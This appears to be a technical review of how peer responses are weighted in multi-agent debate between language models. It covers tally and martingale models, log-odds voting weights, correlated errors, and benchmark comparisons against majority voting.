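# Reweighting peer responses in multi-agent debate between language models

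## Multi-round debate between language models and where a weight can act

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each running copy of a model in the debate is an agent, and the other agents whose answers it reads are its peers. The agents may all be copies of one model, because models pick tokens partly at random and so give different answers to the same question. After the last round the system reports one answer, usually the most common one. A weight is a number or rule that sets how much a peer's response counts, either when another agent revises its answer or in the final vote. Ordinary debate gives every peer the same weight.

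### One question through the rounds

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) illustrates the procedure with a word problem. A caterer expects 36 guests and makes enough hot dogs for half of them to have a second. Then 40 guests arrive, and all of them want two. How many go without a second? The caterer made 54 hot dogs, and the first helping uses 40. That leaves 14 for second helpings, so 26 guests go without.

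Three agents first answer independently, giving 26, 4 and −8. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie.

The system then copies the responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt. The prompt in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) lists the peers' responses, repeats the agent's own previous response, and asks the agent to use the opinions "carefully as additional advice" in revising. In the hot dog debate, one of the agents that had been wrong reads the other responses and changes its answer to 26. Two of the three agents now give 26, so 26 wins the vote whatever the remaining agent answers.

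Yoffe and colleagues make one addition to the standard procedure, a confidence score beside each response, which serves as a weight. In one example, the correct answer had a score of 7 out of 10 and the two wrong answers each had a 4. We can't tell from this example alone whether the score or the arithmetic changed the agent's answer.

Choi and colleagues write the procedure down compactly. Agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,0}$ to question $x$. In round $t$ it receives $R_i^{(t)}$, the previous round's answers from every agent it can see, itself included, and produces a new answer

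$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)}),$$

where $D$ stands for one step of revision. After $T$ rounds a voting function $V$ picks the most common answer. Setting $T = 0$ gives a majority vote without debate, which is a demanding comparison, since Choi and colleagues found that voting alone accounts for most of the gain that earlier work had credited to debate.

### Belief, correction and harmful flip

Suppose that five agents answer a multiple-choice question whose correct option is B.

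| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| After one round | A | A | B | B | A | A |

At the start, agents 4 and 5 are a correct minority, meaning that they hold the correct answer, B, while more agents agree on a wrong one, A. Agent 3 then moves from A to B, which is a correction, and agent 5 moves from B to A, which is a harmful flip (Choi and colleagues call it subversion). The two changes cancel, so A still wins three to two. If agent 5 had kept its answer, agent 3's correction would have given B the majority.

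A shared misconception is a wrong answer that most agents hold before the debate starts. In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents changed their answers on questions with shared misconceptions, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In a version of their system without peer weights, correct agents switched to a wrong answer at rates between 0.148 and 0.410, depending on the benchmark, while wrong agents recovered at rates between 0.075 and 0.173. Correct agents were clearly less stable than wrong ones, although the number of switches in each direction differed less than the rates suggest, because wrong agents outnumber correct ones on these questions.

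Each answer in the table is one sample from the answers an agent might have given. An agent's belief in an option is the probability that it gives that answer, which could be estimated by asking it many times. Agent 3 might answer B 45% of the time and still have started with A, so its move to B could be due to chance rather than its peers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, 2026) accounts for this by comparing debate with agents that reconsider alone for the same number of rounds.

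Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a tally. The agent keeps a count for each option, and its belief in an option is that option's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to the matching count for every response it sees. If agent 3 starts with 9 for B and 11 for A, its belief in B is 0.45. If it then sees two responses for B and three for A, the counts become 11 and 14, and its belief in B falls to 0.44. Responses are treated equally when each adds one, whoever wrote it, and a weight makes that addition larger or smaller.

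### Why every peer counts equally

The procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had identical copies of a model, gpt-3.5-turbo in the first experiments, exchange ordinary text, so the method worked even with a model accessible only through a text interface. They reported better accuracy than majority voting, but also saw agents agree confidently on wrong answers. Weighting all responses equally suits this design because there is no reason in advance to trust one identical copy over another, and a text interface provides little information on which to base a weight.

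Later designers mostly kept this arrangement. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies containing 151 distinct approaches. In 72.2% of the approaches, every agent could read every other, and in 86.1%, messages were passed on unaltered. Among the 97 approaches with a formal rule for the final decision, 46.4% used a majority vote and 5.2% used a weighted vote. They conclude that the field adopted its usual pattern by convention, without systematically comparing alternatives. Their search ended in July 2025, so the survey misses more recent work on weighting.

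Showing all responses on equal terms doesn't give them equal influence. Batra found that the same text had a substantially different influence on an agent's next answer when it was attributed to that agent instead of to a peer. Motger and colleagues point out that early contributions can anchor later ones when agents speak in turn, as they do in 42.4% of the approaches. Influence in an unweighted debate is therefore already uneven, in a way that nobody chose and that has no particular connection with who is right.

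### The places where influence can change

In Choi and colleagues' notation, a designer can alter $R$ (what an agent receives), $D$ (how it revises) or $V$ (how the system votes). In practice, this gives six places where a weight can act.

The crudest way to weight responses is to choose which messages an agent sees, since a response it never reads has a weight of zero. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, let each agent read only some of its peers and matched or beat full exchange with much less computation. They also got better results by putting stronger models in the best-connected positions, which amounts to weighting agents by position. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) redraws the links as the debate proceeds, using confidence, disagreement and past reliability. It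 is less clear whether such selection is worth the trouble. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) points out that earlier work left open how well choosing peers at random would do.

Filtering can also worsen results. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) report gains from hiding probable errors before the next round. But when Jin and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it averaged 0.501 over four benchmarks, against 0.571 for debate with nothing hidden. They suspect the masking sometimes discards useful information.

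A gentler option keeps every message and adds a reliability label to the prompt. Jin and colleagues estimate a score between 0 and 1 for each peer, mark its response as high confidence above 0.55 and low confidence below 0.45, and add no label in between. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) appends an uncertainty score computed from the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. A label can be given to any model that accepts text, but it has no effect unless the receiving model responds to it. Batra's results are mildly encouraging, because a stated track record shifted answers more than a stated professional status did in all three open models tested.

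A designer with access to the receiving model's internals can adjust its attention directly. Attention is the step in which a model gives every earlier token a share of influence over the next token. Yoffe and colleagues multiply the shares of each agent's tokens by a number that rises with that agent's confidence, then rescale them so that the responses together keep their original total. For example, if three responses have shares of 0.2 each and multipliers of 1, 1 and 4, the products are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Halving these restores the total of 0.6 and gives shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.

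Accuracy can depend a good deal on whether a weight is written in the prompt as a label or used to scale attention. Yoffe and colleagues tested both methods with an oracle, an experimental rule that uses the true answer and so supplies a perfect signal. On Mistral-7B, with three agents and three rounds, average accuracy was 0.53 without weights, 0.57 with the oracle's score in the prompt and 0.67 with the oracle scaling attention. The label therefore produced less than a third of the gain from scaling attention, at least for this small model from 2023. When average token entropy, a real uncertainty measure, replaced the oracle, accuracy was 0.54 with the label and 0.55 with scaled attention, so the measure gave both methods little useful signal.

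A rule can also set an agent's answer directly, without persuasion. Choi and colleagues tried two such rules. Under the Conformist rule, an agent keeps its answer if that answer matched the previous round's majority. Under the Follower rule, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise generates a new answer.

Training changes the models before any debate starts. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and train them by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards desired outputs. One part of the reward is for calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Another part is for answering correctly after reading peers' answers and confidence scores. Zhu and colleagues include this part because even well-calibrated scores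 don't help agents that ignore them.

The last place a weight can act is the final vote, where the system adds up the weights of the agents behind each answer instead of counting the agents. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) distinguishes methods that show an agent's confidence to its peers from methods that pass it to an aggregator at the end. It also describes using confidence to decide whether to hold a debate at all, without weighting any agent.

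### Weighting the revision and weighting the vote

Weights at the first five places all affect what agents say next, but a weight at the vote doesn't. In the earlier example, the five first answers were three As and two Bs. If some signal gives agents 4 and 5 double weight at the vote, B wins by four to three. No agent has changed its answer, and a designer who wants to change the weights can recompute the result from the stored answers without running the models again.

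Applying the same double weight during revision may change what agents 1 to 3 write. Their new responses then go into every agent's prompt for the next round, so the effect of a weight, good or bad, can build up from round to round. If a mistaken label on agent 1 leads agents 4 and 5 to switch to A, no weighting of the final answers can recover B, because no agent gives it any longer. But revision can also produce a correct answer that no agent gave at first, which a vote over the first answers cannot do.

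Revision also makes agreement harder to interpret, because agents that have read each other's answers no longer answer independently. On questions with a reference answer, Batra found that debate did slightly better than a majority vote over first answers, but raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with agents reconsidering alone. The models included Qwen3.5-9B, so the effect isn't limited to models from 2024.

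### Weighting without knowing the answer

The system doesn't know which agents are right, so every weight relies on a proxy for correctness that the system can observe and that accompanies right answers often enough to help. Researchers have used four proxies: agreement among the agents, each agent's confidence, its past performance, and the quality of its argument. Any of them can mislead on a given question. In the five-agent example, agreement favours A, which is wrong, so a weight based on agreement would strengthen the error.

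Experimenters, unlike the system, do have the answers, because they test on benchmarks, which are question sets with a key. A handful recur throughout this literature:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, which take two to eight calculations each according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).
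- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each.
- MMLU-Pro, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, is a harder successor with ten options and more reasoning; *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) puts it at over 12,000 questions in 14 fields.
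- GPQA has 448 expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts, experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access 34%; its hardest 198 questions form GPQA Diamond.
- TruthfulQA, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

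A benchmark's format affects how well a weight appears to work. Agents that guess among four options will agree on a wrong one by accident more often than agents that guess among ten. TruthfulQA's questions tend to draw the same mistake from every agent, which makes it a severe test for any weight based on agreement. A benchmark's age matters too. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* describes MMLU as too easy for the best models, which leaves a debate between them few errors to correct. GPQA Diamond and TruthfulQA remain in use. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested on both in October 2026 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model.

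## What a weight must do to move a group toward the truth

A weight is useful only if it makes the group more likely to end on the correct answer. In the tally model of Choi and colleagues, an agent keeps a count for each option and adds the responses it reads. Equal weights in this model do not change the expected belief in the correct answer. Unequal weights raise it if correct responses tend to get more weight than wrong ones on the question at hand, and lower it if wrong responses tend to get more.

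### Why equal counting goes nowhere on average

Choi and colleagues treat an agent's counts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each option is its share of the total count $S$. The correct answer's share, $p$, is the agent's belief in that answer.

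Now let the agent read $n$ responses, of which $C$ are correct. Its count for the correct answer grows from $Sp$ to $Sp + C$ and its total from $S$ to $S + n$, so the new belief is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + C}{S + n}.$$

The number of correct responses is random. Peer $j$ answers correctly with probability $p_j$, its own belief, so on average $C$ equals the sum of the $p_j$. If the beliefs of the agents it reads average out to $p$, that sum is $np$, and

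$$E[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. An agent's belief can still change in a single debate. An agent with six counts for the correct answer and four for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. That belief rises to 0.733 after five correct responses and drops to 0.4 after five wrong ones. But the possible rises and falls, each multiplied by its probability, cancel exactly.

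The proof needs the condition on the neighbours' average, which holds when identical agents all read each other, because they start with the same counts and add the same responses. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own previous answers, but it can fail when agents read only some of their peers. Choi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line. Each starts with one count for the correct answer and one against, and only the first agent answers correctly. After one round their beliefs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three, whose beliefs average 0.383, so its own belief of 0.4 will fall slightly on average. The last agent reads itself and the middle agent, whose beliefs average 0.325, so its belief of 0.25 will tend to rise.

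Differences in ability don't create a gain either. Suppose two agents have total counts of ten each and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, and both read both answers. After one round, their expected beliefs are 0.767 and 0.433. The weaker agent gains as much as the stronger one loses, so the average stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that the group's pooled belief is a martingale when agents are fully connected and have equal totals.

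### Why a vote can still do well

If belief doesn't improve, any improvement has to come from the vote. Choi and colleagues show how much a vote can add. Suppose there are $K$ options and the correct one leads the runner-up by $\Delta$ in belief. With $N$ independent agents, where $N > K/\Delta^2$,

$$P(\text{vote wrong}) \le e^{-(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1)^2}.$$

As $N$ grows, the right-hand side approaches 0 however small the lead, so a large enough group is almost certain to vote correctly. The correct answer only needs more belief than any other option, even if that is less than half.

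The bound is very loose for the group sizes people use. With two options, where each agent picks the correct one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, it doesn't apply until there are more than 50 agents. Direct calculation shows that a majority vote is correct 68.3% of the time with five such agents, about 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101.

All of this assumes that the correct answer starts in the lead. When agents share a misconception, a wrong answer leads, and the vote magnifies that lead instead. A majority vote among five agents that are each right with probability 0.4 is correct only 31.7% of the time, and adding more such agents lowers that figure. A weight could matter most on these questions, because a plain vote doesn't help.

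A vote can become less accurate even when the expected belief stays the same. Suppose five agents each start with counts of six and four, and each reads all five first answers, including its own. A vote over the first answers is correct 68.3% of the time. After one round of equal counting, the average belief is still 0.6, but a vote over the new answers is correct only 67.5% of the time. The agents have all updated on the same first answers, right or wrong, so they now tend to be wrong together.

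### Drift follows the link between weight and correctness

Now let each response add its weight instead of one. Write $W$ for the total weight the agent reads and $W_1$ for the part that falls on correct responses. Then

$$p' - p = \frac{W_1 - pW}{S + W}.$$

Belief in the correct answer rises exactly when the correct responses' share of the weight, $W_1/W$, is larger than $p$.

The expected change is easiest to see if the system rescales the weights so that $W$ is the same in every round. Let $c_j$ be 1 when peer $j$ is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

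$$E[p'] - p = \frac{1}{S + W}\sum_j \Big(\mathrm{Cov}(w_j, c_j) + E[w_j]\,(p_j - p)\Big).$$

The covariance is positive if a peer tends to receive more weight when it is right. The other term is positive if more weight goes to peers that are more accurate than the agent reading them. A designer can therefore try to identify good responses or good agents. With identical copies of one model, $p_j$ equals $p$ for every peer, so only the covariance is left and the designer has to distinguish between responses.

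Return to the agent with counts of six and four, and let it read five peers, each correct with probability 0.6. With equal weights its expected belief stays at 0.600. Now give correct answers a weight of 1.5 and wrong answers a weight of 0.5. If $C$ peers are correct, the new belief is

$$p' = \frac{6 + 1.5C}{10 + 1.5C + 0.5(5 - C)} = \frac{6 + 1.5C}{12.5 + C}.$$

With three correct peers, this gives 0.677, compared with 0.600 under equal weights. Averaging over all possible values of $C$ gives an expected belief of 0.673. Swapping the two weights gives 0.523. The table again shows the vote of five agents with these counts, each of whom reads all five answers.

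| Weights | Expected belief after one round | Vote correct after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.600 | 67.5% |
| 1.5 for correct, 0.5 for wrong | 0.673 | 79.2% |
| 0.5 for correct, 1.5 for wrong | 0.523 | 54.1% |
| Helpful on 80% of questions, misleading on 20% | 0.643 | 74.2% |

The gain and the loss in belief are almost the same size, so weights of this strength raise average belief if they help on slightly more than half of questions. To beat the 68.3% that a vote without debate reaches, the weights in this example would have to help on about 56% of questions, because debate makes the agents' answers less independent and must first make up for that loss.

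### Must the link hold on every question?

Zhu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem about confidence. Each agent reports a confidence score with its answer, and its peers add that score to their counts. If the agents are identical and fully connected, and confidence is positively correlated with correctness, then belief in the correct answer is a submartingale whose expected value never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises.

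In the body of the paper, the correlation holds on average, with more confident answers more likely to be correct than less confident ones. The proof makes a stronger assumption about a single question. For every agent in every round, given the history of beliefs up to that point, the expected share of confidence that falls on correct answers must be at least as large as the agent's belief in the correct answer. This is equivalent to requiring the covariance above to be zero or more in each of these cases, which a correlation measured over a whole benchmark doesn't establish.

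In the last row of the table, the weights help on 80% of questions and mislead on the other 20%. Mean belief rises from 0.600 to 0.643, so the scheme appears to work. But on the questions where the weights mislead, belief falls to 0.523, and it will tend to keep falling as long as the weights favour wrong answers. If those are the questions where the agents share a misconception, the scheme does harm in the cases it was built to fix.

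A weight that correlates with correctness across questions can also neither help nor mislead the group. If every agent states a confidence of 0.9 on easy questions and is right 90% of the time, and states 0.4 on hard questions and is right 40% of the time, the agents are perfectly calibrated. But on any one question all peers have the same weight, so they count equally and expected belief does not change. The scores separate easy questions from hard ones, but to help the debate they must separate right answers from wrong ones on the same question.

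The proof also has a gap. It replaces the expected value of a ratio, the share of confidence on the correct answer, with the ratio of two expected values. These can differ when the total confidence varies. Suppose an agent has half a count for each of two options and reads a single response, which is correct with probability 0.5. A correct response has a weight of 1 or 0.1 with equal chance, so 0.55 on average, and a wrong one always has a weight of 0.5. Confidence is positively correlated with correctness, yet expected belief in the correct answer falls from 0.500 to 0.491. This happens because extra weight has diminishing returns in this model, so the variable weights on correct answers raise belief less than a constant weight of 0.55 would. Holding the total weight fixed closes the gap, and the attention scaling of Yoffe and colleagues does something similar by restoring the responses'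 original total. The gap also shrinks when an agent's own counts are large compared with the weight it reads, so it matters much less than the need for a link on every question.

### The best weights for a vote

For a vote without debate, the best weights have been known since the 1980s. The result comes from Nitzan and Paroush, and also from Grofman and colleagues. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate it, independent voters choosing between two options should each have a weight of

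$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the voter's known accuracy. This is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right.

If the two options are initially equally likely, a vote from someone with accuracy $p_i$ multiplies the odds of the chosen option by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. When votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The option whose voters have the larger sum is more probable.

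A voter who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 80% voter outvotes three 60% voters, whose weights add up to 1.22. A voter at 50% gets zero, and a voter below 50% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other option.

With more than two options, the accuracy an agent needs for a positive weight falls below 50%. The formula in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) implies a weight of $\log\big((K-1)p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$ for $K$ options, if a mistaken agent is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. On a four-option question, an agent that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69. Equally accurate agents all get the same weight, and *Beyond Majority Voting* proves that the plain majority vote is then optimal. For copies of a single model, this agrees with the covariance formula, since the model's overall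 accuracy gives no reason to prefer one copy's answer to another's.

Two conditions are hard to meet in practice. The voters must be independent, and their accuracies must be known. Berend and Kontorovich point out that the original theorem doesn't cover accuracies estimated from data. A voter with ten correct answers out of ten would get an infinite weight if the estimated accuracy were taken literally.

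Suppose three agents always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while a fourth answers independently and is right 70% of the time. The log-odds weights total 1.22 for the three agents and 0.85 for the fourth, because the formula counts the shared answer as three separate pieces of evidence. The three therefore always outvote the fourth, and the group is right 60% of the time instead of the 70% it would reach by following the fourth agent.

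Language models can come very close to always voting alike. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports on repeated calls to language models for trading signals. A majority of three calls would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 59.9% of the time, roughly the same as a single call. The correlation between calls was 0.96, which made three voters equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones. Reweighting cannot change the result when every voter gives the same answer. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes the limiting case, in which voters who always vote alike are right with probability $p$ regardless of their number or the voting rule.

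Correlated errors and shared misconceptions are closely related. In the model in *Unanimously Bullish*, calls are independent given the chance of being right on a particular question, but that chance varies between questions. A correlation near 1 means that the chance is close to 0 or 1 on nearly every question. Agents then agree on most questions, rightly or wrongly, so their agreement does little to show whether they are right.

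*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that approve or reject a proposal. When their votes are more strongly correlated for bad proposals than for good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote.

### Why agreeing peers come to dominate

The tally model gives peers a fairly gentle pull. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe a much stronger one. They suppose that an agent first infers a latent concept, meaning an underlying idea or interpretation of the question, and then writes a response that fits it. Let $\theta$ be a possible concept, $x$ the question and $z_j$ the response of agent $j$ in the previous round. Under their assumptions, the probability that an agent now gives response $z$ is proportional to

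$$\sum_\theta \underbrace{P(z\mid\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}_{\text{the agent alone}}\;\underbrace{\prod_j P(z_j\mid\theta)}_{\text{pull of the responses}}.$$

All the probabilities are the agent's own. Without the product at the end, the formula describes how the agent would answer by itself. The product reweights each concept by how well it explains the responses the agent has read.

Because the pull is a product, it builds up quickly. Suppose an agent considers the right concept four times as likely as a wrong one, and each peer is twice as likely to give the wrong answer under the wrong concept as under the right one. One wrong answer cuts the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, a second makes them even, and a third makes them 1 to 2, so the agent's belief in the right concept falls from 0.8 to 0.33. Under the tally model, an agent that starts with eight counts for the correct answer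 and two against would still have a belief of 0.62 in it after reading the same three responses.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of agreeing responses grows, the concept that best explains them comes to determine an agent's next answer, regardless of the agent's initial view or the other peers' responses. They also prove that with many identical agents, the most likely concept almost never changes from one round to the next. Both results hold whether or not the concept is right. Agents share a misconception when they treat a wrong concept as a better explanation than the right one for most questions of a certain kind. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share the misconception.

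Their experiment with GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral is consistent with this. They chose a target answer at random, varied how many of the 11 responses gave it, and showed all 11 to a model. The more responses gave the target, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Since the target was random, its correctness can't explain this effect.

As in the log-odds example, the product wrongly treats every response as new evidence, even when several come from the same training data and the same mistake. A weight could enter this model as an exponent, with $P(z_j\mid\theta)^{w_j}$ replacing $P(z_j\mid\theta)$. Three responses that repeat one another would then each have an exponent of one third and together count as one response. Giving extra weight to answers that many agents share instead strengthens a pull toward those answers that is already too strong.

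### Agents that read reasons

So far, each response has counted as little more than a vote. Real agents also read the reasoning, and a good argument from one peer can outweigh a bad one from several. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the tally model reduces belief updating to counting. It leaves out the order in which an agent sees the responses and anything the agent works out for itself.

An example in their appendix shows how counting can miss a correct answer. The question asks which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Of the five responses an agent reads, including its own, two say waning crescent, two say full and one says third quarter, which is correct. The stated confidence scores add up to 5 for waning crescent, 6 for full and 2 for third quarter. Counting and confidence weighting both favour a wrong answer, but the agent switches from full to third quarter because it finds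 that peer's reasoning the strongest. The agent's explanation is muddled, and this is one transcript that the researchers selected, so it shows only that such a correction can happen.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, argue that this kind of correction lets debate beat a majority vote without any added weights. Like Estornell and Liu, they model agents as inferring a latent concept. Their main conditions are these:

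- The right concept leads to correct answers more often than any other concept does.
- Every agent finds the question more probable under the right concept than under any other.
- Responses are independent once the concept is fixed.
- At least one first response fits the right concept better than it fits any other.

They argue that accuracy rises in every round, starting from that one good response, until the debated answer is more likely to be correct than a vote over the first answers.

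If an agent knows how likely each response is under each concept, and its peers answer according to the right concept, Bayesian updating raises its belief in that concept on average. Such an agent learns more from correct responses than from wrong ones, so the weight it gives a response is in effect linked to correctness.

But the conditions exclude the hard cases, because requiring every agent to find the question most probable under the right concept leaves almost no room for what Estornell and Liu call a misconception. The proof also assumes that one good response will prevail, which isn't guaranteed. If that response favours the right concept by two to one and four others each favour the wrong concept by two to one, together they shift the odds by a factor of eight toward the wrong concept. The second weak assumption is that the first vote is hardly more accurate than the average agent.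 This contradicts the vote theorem of Choi and colleagues, which implies that 101 independent agents, each right 60% of the time, give a vote that is right about 98% of the time. Raising average accuracy from 60% to 70% would not be enough to beat that vote.

Hu and colleagues found that debate can either raise or lower accuracy. With seven agents and up to ten rounds, debate between copies of Gemini-2.0-Flash raised accuracy from 77.75% for the vote to 81.83% on LLMBar, a test of judging which of two responses follows an instruction better. With Llama-3.1-8B, debate lowered accuracy from 81.80% to 74.00% on sports questions from the BIG-Bench collection. Both models are old, and neither result shows how a current model would do.

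In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) consider the two theories compatible. In their view, Choi and colleagues describe a neutral regime, where agents are symmetric and debate only redistributes what they know, while Hu and colleagues describe a corrective regime, where interaction amplifies a correct response. Yoa, Sim and colleagues suggest debating only when the corrective regime is likely.

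The two theories can both hold, and which one applies depends on whether a correct response moves an agent further than a wrong one does. Having a correct response present isn't enough. In the tally example, with five responses each correct with probability 0.6, at least one is correct 99% of the time, yet expected belief doesn't move. Agents that can recognise good reasoning already give correct responses more weight, but if agents can't do this, someone has to supply the weight.

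Choi and colleagues found little sign of a built-in weight in small models. When they repeated single rounds of a sparsely connected debate on formal logic questions, average accuracy rose or fell by no more than about 0.02 for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over five rounds of full exchange, the Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.405 on the same benchmark and rose from 0.823 to 0.834 on commonsense questions. Under a martingale model, accuracy would have stayed flat in both cases, so that model is only an approximation, and on the logic questions the agents did worse than counting predicts.

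## Baselines, ceilings and measures for judging a weighting scheme

A weighted debate can beat a single agent even if its weights don't help, because it collects several answers, gives every agent another attempt and uses many more tokens. Four comparisons control for these factors one at a time.

| Compare the weighted debate with | A gain then can't come merely from |
|---|---|
| A majority vote over the agents' first answers | having several answers |
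| The same agents revising without seeing their peers | a second attempt |
| The same debate with equal weights | reading peers |
| A larger vote that uses as many tokens | extra computation |

### The vote over first answers

Every debate already contains the agents' first answers, so a vote over them requires no extra model calls. Choi and colleagues compared this vote with nine versions of five-agent debate, which varied in the number of rounds and in which agents read which others' answers. They used seven benchmarks: arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text), CommonsenseQA, and HH-RLHF (choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts).

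| Average accuracy | One agent | Best debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.7205 | 0.7377 | 0.7691 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.6203 | 0.6990 | 0.7242 |

The comparison slightly favours debate because it uses the best of nine debate versions, chosen after the results were known. Nearly all of the Qwen gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 0.99 and debate 0.76. Over the other six benchmarks, debate averages 0.734 and the vote 0.732. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate version on six of the seven benchmarks. Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks and GPT-4 on four, and there the vote and the best debate version were within about one point of each other. These results are consistent with the martingale account.

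The method used to extract answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with the answer extractor from earlier work, debate beat voting by 0.7533 to 0.6700. After they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 0.9400 to 0.8867. The earlier extractor had missed correct answers and marked them wrong.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debate had been put at a disadvantage by long transcripts silently overflowing the models' context windows, which limit how much text a model can read at once. Correcting this error moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to roughly level with it. Across 23 open models and four tasks, debate among three agents then averaged 84.4%, compared with 80.4% for one agent and 84.8% for a vote over nine samples.

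Debate sometimes beats the vote over first answers by a wide margin. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,525 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of one small open model (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B). Debate corrected 804 wrong majorities and lost 251 correct ones, which put it 8.5 points above the first vote. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, since three agents choosing among ten options can easily give three different answers, and Li and colleagues settled such ties alphabetically.

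### A second look without peers

An agent asked to reconsider may change its answer whether or not it has read anyone else's. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and the researchers followed up 1,040 of the questions on which the agents disagreed. That gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer:

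- In the self-reflection condition, it saw only its own previous answer.
- In the stance-only condition, it also saw its four peers' answers.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it saw their reasoning as well.

Under self-reflection, 37.0% of the pairs changed. Showing the peers' answers raised this to 46.9%, and adding their reasoning raised it to 50.6%. More than half of the agents that changed after seeing their peers' answers had also changed without seeing them, though not always to the same answer. Counting every change during a debate as peer influence therefore greatly overstates that influence.

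Hao and colleagues then looked at the 3,277 pairs whose answers had not changed under self-reflection. When shown their peers' answers, 960 of these pairs (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer. Of these switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

| What the agents saw | Accuracy of individual agents, disputed questions | Group accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
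|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (first answers) | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Own answer | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Own and peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Own and peers' answers, with peers' reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Seeing peers' answers and reasoning raised individual accuracy by 3.7 points over self-reflection but did not change the accuracy of the majority vote. An individual correction helps the vote only if it changes the majority answer. Compared with self-reflection, full debate corrected 107 wrong majorities but made 107 correct ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

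The 95% interval for the difference in group accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points across all 4,900 questions. Only 1,040 of them had a dispute to settle, and as a share of those, the interval allows a gain or loss of up to about 2.8 points.

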